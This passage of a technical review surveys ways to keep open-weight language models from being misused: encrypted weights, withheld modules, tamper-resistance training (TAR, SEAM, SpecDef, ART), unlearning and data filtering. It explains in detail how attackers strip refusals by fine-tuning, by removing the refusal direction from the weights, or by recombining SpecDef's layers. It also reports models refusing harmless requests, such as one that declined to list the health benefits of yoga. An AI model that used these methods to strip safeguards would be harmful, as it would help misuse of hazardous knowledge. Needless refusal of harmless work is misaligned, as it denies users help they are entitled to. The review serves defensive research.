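The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of wᵢ wherever kᵢ has a one. Sbox is a fixed substitution table, here the one from AES, the most widely used standard cipher. A user with the master key reverses both steps for each query, so that the readable model doesn't stay in memory. A wrong key produces random answers.

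The experiments used three small image classifiers, the largest with about 1.25 million parameters. An attacker who fine-tuned the encrypted networks on 10% of the training data never got above chance, but this probably shows only that encrypted weights are a very poor starting point for training. For Fashion-MNIST, 10% of the data is 6,000 labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those would do far better than chance, so a sensible attacker would discard the encrypted weights. The same objection applies to the attack on AdaLoc, since public networks already trained on other photographs are easy to obtain. Retraining from the locked file is a fair test only when that file is the attacker's best starting point.

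Encrypting the weights hides what they contain, but so would encrypting the whole file with an ordinary cipher, and either way the public receives nothing it can use. Encryption becomes interesting for open-weight models when it covers only a part that the rest of the model can work without.

### Withholding a module

The most direct way to keep an ability from people who have a copy of the model is to leave out the weights that produce it. The developer publishes a model that works without those weights and gives them to authorised users as a separate module, which serves as the key.

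*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested GRAM, a training method that confines each guarded subject to its own removable module. One model had 800 million parameters and four modules of 49.2 million parameters each, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module left the model about as weak in that subject as one that had never trained on it, while keeping the module made it nearly as strong as a model trained on everything. Several modules also worked together without interfering with one another, so four modules allow 16 combinations of access.

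The team then fine-tuned the reduced models on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. The models resisted learning it about as well as models that had never seen the subject, and this resistance grew with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the ability, as would happen with a model that never had it. They measured only prediction error, and they don't know whether later training, for example to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

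| Design | What the key contains | Published model without the key | Fine-tuning attack without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models (El Feghali and colleagues) | A list of swaps | Works, lacks the private material | Half the private facts revealed none of the rest |
| AdaLoc (Wang and colleagues) | Values for 5% of the neurons | Guesses | 6.1% to 28.3% accuracy with 20% of the data |
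| Deep-Lock (Alam and Mukhopadhyay) | One master key | Guesses | Chance accuracy with 10% of the data |
| Withheld module (Roland and colleagues) | The module's weights | Works, weak in the guarded subject | About as resistant as a model never trained on the subject |

Only the methods in the first and last rows leave the public with a useful model, so they are the realistic candidates for an open-weight release. El Feghali and colleagues object to withholding adapters because the release is no longer fully open, the extra weights are a burden to distribute and serve, and outside researchers can't study them.

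The argument about serving is somewhat persuasive for a company that handles many kinds of customer on the same machines, but the others are weaker. A tiered model's file is complete, but without the key nobody can run or study the private arrangement either. As for distribution, El Feghali and colleagues calculate that an adapter for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 1.9 GiB. The model itself takes about 200 GB, so a laboratory that can download the model can also download the adapter.

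A developer who wants a small key and a single public release could encrypt the module with a standard cipher and publish it next to the model. The key would be 32 bytes, shorter than any list of swaps. The module's secrecy would rest on a cipher that cryptographers have tried to break for decades, whereas a hidden permutation has had only one set of tests, by the team that designed it.

The difference matters because nobody can recall released weights. If someone works out in 2030 how to find the swaps, they will be able to unlock the private knowledge in every copy of a tiered model downloaded since 2026. A module that the developer never published cannot be discovered this way, although a customer can still leak it. A leak would do the same damage in any of these designs, because an authorised user who has applied the key can save and upload the unlocked model.

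## Hardening the control against fine-tuning and editing

Withholding a module protects only what the developer leaves out of the released file. A refusal or a learned off-switch has to stay in the file, where anyone can retrain or edit it. Hardening makes such a control more difficult to remove, through extra training or a change to the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, the aim is for removal to take effort closer to a full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

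Hardening has so far fallen well short of this. The methods below slow the attacks they were designed for, but attackers who change their approach still defeat them with modest resources.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, in 2024. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats this cycle:

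1. An inner loop copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The result is attack(θ).
2. An outer loop measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original θ so that the next one does worse.
3. The same adjustment also includes a term that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

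λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over a range of simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. L_retain is the prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's internal activations and their values before hardening. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 training steps is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient found at the attacked copy directly to the original.

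The defense depends heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, which pushes the attacked copy toward giving every possible next word the same probability. This reward eventually worked along the whole simulated attack. They had also tried rewarding a high error on the attacker's own training data, but the model learned to raise the error for the first few steps of an attack and then let it fall again. For refusals, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

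TAR's original results on restricting knowledge looked strong. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, a hardened model with 8 billion parameters answered an average of 35.2% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for guessing. But hardening also cut the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was never very good at protecting refusals, which matters most for a keyed refusal. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

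The result on knowledge didn't hold up when the attack settings changed. Qi and colleagues overturned TAR's original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed or the training data, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They fine-tuned a TAR-hardened Llama-3.1-8B model on biosecurity material and measured how many steps it needed to answer 60% of the test questions correctly. At the lowest rate, it had reached only 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at still higher rates it took between 66 and 76.

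The attack on the unprotected model took about 30 steps at the second-lowest rate and 10 to 20 at the higher ones. TAR made the attack three to seven times longer, though part of that delay came from the TAR model's lower starting score. This is a small obstacle, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out.

### SEAM: making misuse training damage the model

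*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that lets the attacker train the model but is designed to make the result useless.

Let g_a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and g_b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. One step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_a, which changes the error on harmless tasks by roughly

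−η ( g_a · g_b )

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the model gets slightly better at harmless tasks as well. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model towards the second case by minimising

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos( g_a, g_b )

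The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. L_ul rewards error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to change the model more and does more damage to it in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse. Without it, the model's general performance fell to near guessing before any attack. Computing the cosine's gradient exactly would require second derivatives for a network with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it by comparing first derivatives at slightly different weight settings.

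A hardened Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters stayed safe under weak attacks. The strongest attack reduced its average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Fine-tuning for harmless tasks still worked. The hardened model reached 94.4% on opinion classification, compared with 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%. A hospital could therefore still adapt the model to its notes, which is an advantage over a defence that blocks all training.

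An attacker can try to avoid the damage by mixing in harmless examples, which repair the model's general abilities while the harmful ones remove its refusals. The evidence on whether this works conflicts. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, Wang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 9.5% for SEAM and 76.6% for the original model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that an attack using only 10% harmful data succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% against an unprotected model.

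These tests differ in the model, the data used to train SEAM, the length of the attack and the scoring method, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Still, a developer can't choose the attacker's data, and the second result suggests that SEAM may offer little protection against data that its training didn't cover.

### Attackers can keep training

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR and SEAM, and found that each one relies on the attacker being limited. Some protect the model against changes up to a certain size, some scramble the activations that harmful answers currently use, some simulate a short attack, and some tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. Nothing keeps an attacker within those limits once the weights are public.

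The team tested six of the defences, though not TAR or SEAM, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the six, like SEAM, aim to make the model self-destruct. The attacker trained for longer, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one Llama model, at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

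Some results were better, but they are too scattered for a developer to rely on. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is what a self-destructing model is supposed to do.

A developer can simulate longer attacks, but only until release, while attackers can decide how long to train after seeing how the model responds. The specification for Model V, the invented virology model, allows $2,000 for a small fine-tuning run. At $2 an hour, that buys 1,000 processor-hours, enough for far more than the 64 steps in TAR's inner loop.

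### SpecDef: making all training diverge

Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond very differently to training. Suppose an output depends only on the product of two weights, u and v. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a product of 1. A small gradient step changes the product in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. At the same learning rate, the product therefore changes about 50 times as much in the second network.

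SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, uses this freedom to make training overshoot. Rosati and colleagues define the kind of change they want by two conditions:

- *Spectral control.* The largest singular value of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, must be at least some chosen number c. This value measures how sharply the loss curves.
- *Functional invariance.* The model's outputs must change by no more than a small amount ε.

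The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Any weight matrix θ can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ contains the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a factor α, using a diagonal matrix T, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

θ′ = U T Σ Vᵀ

θ_comp = U T⁻¹ Uᵀ

Multiplying θ_comp by θ′ gives θ_comp θ′ = UΣVᵀ = θ, so the network computes what it did before. But the loss now curves far more sharply, because the lower bound on its curvature grows with the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

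A loss with a single weight shows why this stops training. If the loss is ½Lw², one gradient step multiplies w by (1 − ηL). When ηL is greater than 2, each step overshoots zero and leaves w farther from it than before, so w grows without limit. If L is one million, the learning rate has to stay below two millionths. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth, so a large enough α leaves the attacker no rate that works for those models.

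When SpecDef was applied to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B with α at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model on biosecurity material diverged within about ten steps, at all five learning rates tested. Optimisers that adapt to curvature didn't get around the defence at high values of α. General test scores changed by at most one point, even with α at one billion. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

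Setting α too low can help the attacker. In harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the unprotected model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 60%. With α at 1,000, the three runs stopped after 33 steps on average, with a mean score of 67%, although at least one had diverged. With α at one million, all the runs diverged and the score was about 4%.

SpecDef has two serious drawbacks for an open-weight release. First, it blocks training on every kind of data, so the hospital can't adapt the model either, and Model V would fail its requirement to survive three typical fine-tuning jobs. Second, the cancelling layer sits beside the layer it cancels. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can recombine the two and restore the original matrix with almost no effort. They left the layers undisguised because they could prove that a disguise would not be enough.

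### A limit on slowing the attacker down

The first of the proof's two parts shows that a developer can raise the curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs unchanged, only through the weight matrices. This part assumes bounded inputs and a network built as a chain of weight matrices with activation functions between them. Neither the activation functions nor their first two derivatives may amplify differences by much. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to other common architectures under further technical assumptions.

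The second part gives the cost of undoing the change. Let n be the number of weight matrices and M the largest singular value among them. For any whole number k, an attacker can bring the largest singular value down to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers, without changing what the model computes.

Suppose M is one million and k is 3. The cube root of one million is 100, so each matrix becomes a chain of three, none of which stretches anything by more than 100. A network with 30 matrices needs at most 60 extra layers. If the developer raises M a millionfold, to one trillion, the attacker can still get back to 100 by choosing k = 6, which needs at most 150 extra layers instead of 60.

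The team confirmed the pattern by experiment. When SpecDef protected one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, two added layers defeated an α of one million, and three defeated an α of one billion. They also protected every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, and measured how much the attacker had to enlarge it before training worked again:

| Value of α | Growth in model size needed to undo SpecDef |
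|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1 million | About 6 times |
| 10 million | About 10 times |

These figures are relative to the protected model, which SpecDef had already made more than twice as large as the original. For the largest α, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

For a small model this is a minor nuisance. If the same growth applied to Model V, the attacker would have to train a network with well over 100 billion parameters, which is too much for a hobbyist with one machine but not for a professional team. The attacker might then be able to shrink the model by multiplying the chains back together, so people who download the stripped copy would not need extra computing power.

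The theorem covers only defences that work by slowing training down, not those that remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold some of the weights. SEAM is a borderline case, since it is designed more to spoil the result of training than to delay it. The theorem also shows only that an attack using this much compute exists. Attacks using less may work, as recombining SpecDef's layers does. The theorem doesn't cover attackers with the resources to train or imitate the whole model, or those who use prompts or edit the weights directly. Rosati and colleagues suggest that real security guarantees may have to come from other methods, such as hardware checks or forms of encryption that allow computation.

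Attackers can also use harmless-looking changes of this kind to speed training up. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled parts of a model without changing its outputs and found that this alone altered how quickly fine-tuning worked. A claim that a model resists 500 steps may therefore describe only the particular numbers in the released file. They define a certificate of tamper resistance as a lower bound B with

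B ≤ min over attacks A of τ(θ; A)

where τ is the number of updates that attack A needs to bring the error on harmful answers below a set threshold. The bound has to hold for the fastest attack in a stated family, which can include rescaling the weights first. A developer who publishes a figure for tamper resistance should say which family it covers.

### The refusal direction

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all defend against fine-tuning, but many people who strip models edit the weights directly. The method behind most such edits comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 chat models harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the internal activations, and took the difference between the two averages:

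r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This difference is the refusal direction. Removing the part of every activation along r made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding r to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. The effect appeared in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

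An attacker can make the removal permanent by changing the weights. This requires white-box access but no training or examples of harmful answers. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that the edit takes minutes on consumer hardware and that stripped versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release.

The single-direction account of refusal is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that they had distinct directions, and that removing one left other components of refusal in place. However, Russinovich describes newer variants of the attack that remove several directions at once.

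### How hardened models cope with editing

Kuo and colleagues tested whether models hardened against fine-tuning also resist this kind of edit. They applied 96 variants of the edit to each version of Llama-3.1-8B and counted a harmful request as answered if any variant worked. They also tested a single variant that they had chosen beforehand using separate questions. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and each model's score before editing on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

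| Model | No attack | One chosen edit | Best of 96 edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | Not reported | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered little protection against weight editing. Its loss trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages it, but someone who edits the weights directly never follows the fine-tuning gradient and so doesn't trigger the damage.

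TAR did much better, especially against a single edit. The single-edit column is probably more relevant to a stripped copy uploaded for others, because that copy has to work as one file. But the TAR model had also lost more than 20 points on MMLU, so part of its apparent safety may come from being a weaker model. The result was also not repeated in a second test by the same team, where editing succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. That test used different questions and a different model to judge the answers.

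Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, after "abliteration", the common name for removing the refusal direction. Like TAR, it rehearses the attack during training. It simulates the edit on each layer, picks the layer where the edit does most to bring back harmful answers, and minimises

L = − γ₁ · log( error of the edited model on harmful answers ) + γ₂ · ( error of the unedited model on refusals )

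where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The first term falls as the edited model gets worse at producing harmful answers, and the second keeps the released model refusing.

On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of editing from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. In the second test, on Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut the editing success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together had the best overall result in that test, with success rates of 67% for editing and 43% for fine-tuning.

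This is progress, but Model V's specification allows at most 10% for either kind of attack. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. It trains against a simulated edit of one layer at a time, so, like TAR, it may be weak against attacks that the simulation left out. Another method that Russinovich reviews plants a decoy direction for attackers to remove, but attackers who measured the direction again succeeded 65% of the time.

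### Getting the key holder past the hardening

None of these methods includes a key, so they make the refusal harder to remove for everyone, including the vetted laboratory that should be able to unlock it.

The simplest solution is for the developer to keep the unhardened model and give it to authorised users. The key is then the whole model, about 16 GB for Model V, and a single leaked copy makes the hardening pointless.

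Hardening works only if the unhardened version has never been public. The experiments with TAR, SEAM and SpecDef started from models that anyone can download, which is fine for research but would be pointless for a release. Russinovich states this condition for *Fool's Gold*, whose defence fails if a clean original is available.

The key could be smaller if the hardening makes a simple change to the weights. *Fool's Gold* trains a small adapter and merges it into the model, so the two versions differ by a low-rank matrix, which can be stored compactly. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, an adapter of rank 32, as Russinovich uses, takes about 590,000 numbers instead of 59 million. A laboratory could subtract the adapter to recover the original. TAR and SEAM generally adjust the weights more broadly, so their difference files would probably be nearly as large as the model.

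A developer might prefer to combine hardening with a password in the prompt. TAR's version for hazardous knowledge conflicts with this because it trains the model to be uncertain about the material the password should release. Its version for refusals might fit better, since it only requires the model to prefer refusing, but that version was weaker.

Withholding the guarded knowledge in a separate module avoids the conflict, but hardening the public model first may also make it harder for the developer to train that module. Training the module first avoids this problem, but hardening then changes the weights the module was trained to work with. The developer would have to check that the module still works with the hardened model.

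### Hardening an off-switch

The main tests of TAR, SEAM, SpecDef and ART concern refusals or hazardous knowledge, and SpecDef's also cover image generation. None involves an off-switch with a secret trigger. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) says existing defences inside the model mainly preserve refusal or broad safety training. The closest case to an off-switch in the SpecDef experiments is the 360-million-parameter model, which produces no text when asked harmful questions. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed that behaviour.

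TAR would be the easiest to adapt. The developer could replace its tamper-resistance loss with

L_TR = − log p( stop | t + x )

and calculate it on the attacked copy, where t is the secret trigger and x an ordinary prompt. The simulated attacks would include ordinary fine-tuning jobs, such as training on hospital notes, which might otherwise wear the switch away by accident. This could work better than it does for refusals, for as long as the trigger stays secret.

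SEAM seems poorly suited to protecting this control. An attacker would train the model to answer normally after the trigger, which is almost the same task as training it to answer normally without the trigger. The gradients for the two tasks will therefore tend to point the same way, and forcing them apart would probably damage the model before anyone attacked it. SpecDef could protect a learned switch from fine-tuning, but it would block everyone's fine-tuning.

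An experiment in *Fool's Gold* comes closer to an off-switch than any of these. Russinovich trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model to produce a harmless marker on certain prompts. The training simulated the removal of the refusal direction for one version but not for the other.

| How the model learned the marker | Marker appears before the edit | Marker appears after the edit |
|---|---|---|
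| Under a simulated edit | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary training | 78.31% | 0.14% |

In the second row, the most common way of removing a refusal also erased an unrelated behaviour almost completely. If a learned off-switch reacted the same way, people could remove it without knowing it existed.

The first row is more encouraging, since it suggests that a developer could train a model to stop when someone strips its refusals. Such a stop needs no secret message, so a host couldn't block it by filtering inputs, and an outsider couldn't use it to shut down other people's copies. But it wouldn't be a keyed control, because the key holder couldn't start it or call it off.

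Russinovich used the effect to produce false answers instead of a stop. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of the edited model's answers to hazardous requests contained a serious error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence. A stop would be safer for anyone who might act on a false answer, but the attacker would know at once that the edit had failed. The false answers gave only partial protection, because an attacker who compared 64 answers to the same question could piece together a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on one model, and considerably more on some others. The defence also isn't meant to stop an attacker who already has correct answers to train on.

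## Removing the knowledge that a refusal guards

Hardening a refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead remove that knowledge, so that an attacker gains little by stripping the refusal.

Unlearning takes the fewest resources of the ways to try to remove the knowledge that a refusal guards. It works on a finished model but mostly hides the knowledge. Changing how the model learns in the first place works better, though results vary widely across experiments on how much better.

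### Unlearning a finished model

The usual standard of comparison is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It disrupts the model's internal activations whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe its loss as a sum of two terms, which in simplified form are

L = ‖ h(x) − r ‖² + ‖ h(z) − h₀(z) ‖²

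Here x is hazardous text, z is harmless text, h gives the model's activations at chosen layers, h₀ gives the original model's activations there, and r is a random vector. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards meaningless values, so that later layers get no useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original model's.

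ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's outputs instead. It compares the next-word probabilities the model gives for an expert author with those it gives for a novice, then trains the model to shift towards the novice's probabilities on the unwanted subject.

Both losses depend on what the model computes for sample texts, so neither measures whether the facts are still stored in the weights. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. No real unlearning method could be expected to do better, since a developer wouldn't normally have an ideal model to copy.

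When the team fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. So two models can behave identically while one still retains most of the skill that training was meant to remove.

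### How fast the knowledge comes back

Rosati and colleagues compared nine unlearning and hardening methods, including TAR, on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and scored it on 255 others. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows the average number of training steps needed to score above 60%, at four learning rates. GradDiff is a simple method that trains the model to predict hazardous text badly.

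| What the developer did | Score before the attack | Lowest rate | 5 times that | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Not within 510 | 223, with wide variation | 70 | 50 |

ELM lowered the score to below random guessing, but the attacker needed at most 27 more training steps than with the unmodified model. At the highest learning rate, every method except TAR failed within 20 to 63 steps. RMU and GradDiff withstood the attack at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker can choose a higher one.

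The 60% target is higher than the untouched model's score, so part of every run trained the model to do better on this test than it ever had. The right comparison is therefore the first row, and the unlearning methods did little better than that.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't relearn quickly what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about biological threats from a large body of text and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their filter has two stages:

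1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in, and these make up about 92% of the pretraining text.
2. A small text classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those that it scores as hazardous.

A stricter version skips the classifier and discards everything the term list flags. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strict filter also discards many harmless biology documents. Even so, the model trained on the filtered data averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% without filtering.

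Running both stages on all the text added 0.83% to the training computation. For Model V, which costs $1 million to train, that would be about $8,300.

O'Brien and colleagues found that other models could answer 32% of the WMDP-Bio questions from the four choices alone. On the remaining questions, the strictly filtered model scored 35% and the unfiltered one 43%. When the models had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing all four, the scores were 24% and 36%. The filtered model then did no better than guessing, but the unfiltered one also scored low, so these experiments can't show how well filtering would work on a highly capable model.

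The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the post-training defences the team tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those defences but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A hospital could therefore adapt such a model without accidentally bringing the knowledge back.

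The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which comes to $68 at $2 per processor-hour, well under the $2,000 that Model V's specification allows for a small fine-tuning run. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since WMDP's data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That seems right for unpublished methods, but much less so for anything in the open literature.

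Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when given it. Adding circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles the activations for hazardous text, mostly prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

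### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their comparison, and at the highest learning rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps. This seems hard to reconcile with resistance to 10,000 steps.

The learning rate is part of the explanation. At a third of that rate, the model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. But O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between these two, so something else must also differ.

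The most likely explanation is the training material. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself. After 126 steps the model had seen about 750 of these questions, which is probably too few to teach much virology but may be enough to teach how correct answers on this test are worded. Such cues can help without any knowledge of the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

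To estimate the size of this effect, suppose fine-tuning taught the filtered model every shortcut and no biology. It would get all of the guessable 32% of questions right and still get 35% of the rest, for a total of about 55%. Only the last few points would have to come from real knowledge.

There is some evidence against this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, and its score on the harder questions rose by only 2 points. So familiarity with the format isn't enough to raise the score much, though this training wouldn't have taught the shortcuts specific to WMDP-Bio.

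Rosati and colleagues also report a more worrying result at the lower learning rate, where the first attack had failed. When they averaged over more examples before each adjustment, the model passed 60% in around 200 steps. They suggest that filtering may partly work by making the training signal hard to follow, which would protect much less than the model lacking the knowledge. This attack used the same kind of questions, so the doubt about shortcuts applies here too. Scoring it only on questions without shortcuts would show how much biology the model had learned.

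The 10,000-step result applies to attackers who train the model on papers. An attacker with a few hundred good questions and answers may need far less training.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Filtering training data does not help a developer who has already trained a model. Lee and colleagues found that a new model trained to copy another model's outputs does not inherit its hidden knowledge, and they use this to make unlearning last. The developer unlearns the subject as usual, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. In the language and arithmetic experiments, some of these new models relearned the unwanted skill nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

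Training from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α) θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the original left). A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. The strongest setting matched filtered training for 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

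For Model V, that would be $600,000 to $800,000, compared with $8,300 for a filter applied in time. Distillation makes more sense for a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. The method slowed relearning on WMDP in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell by almost 5 points. Other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. Their explanation is plausible but untested at full scale.

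### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can go

Filters miss things, and a larger model may learn more from whatever slips through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the model see everything but control where it stores the unwanted subject. In their Wikipedia experiment they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Training then depends on the label:

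- Text labelled as the unwanted subject runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains everything in the normal way.

At the end the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The method works despite labelling errors because the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved parameters handle most of a subject, unlabelled text about it mainly changes those parameters too. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on one million Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

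The team removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, then counted the fine-tuning steps it needed to match a model trained on everything. Relearning took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after a loose filter, and 350 after either a strict filter or the new method. The new method therefore improves on filtering by coping better with mislabelled text, but hardly improves resistance to an attacker. It uses about 5% more computation.

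Roland and colleagues, whose removable modules work on the same principle, also found that their method removed knowledge far better than filtering did when only part of the data was labeled. In a test on children's stories, the method handled up to 20 separate topics, although slightly more of each removed topic remained as the number of topics grew.

### Pushing the knowledge away during training

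Developers can also make the filter more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gives a better balance between lost and kept abilities. It warns that a sufficiently capable model might still learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the discarded text to use. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary steps took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the model's predictions of such papers up to the level of an unfiltered model:

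| Method, with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The advantage over plain filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in this one, which is encouraging for larger models. The model lost little general ability but became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

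In absolute terms the barrier is still low. At about 6,000 tokens a paper, the attacker needs roughly 350 papers instead of 17.

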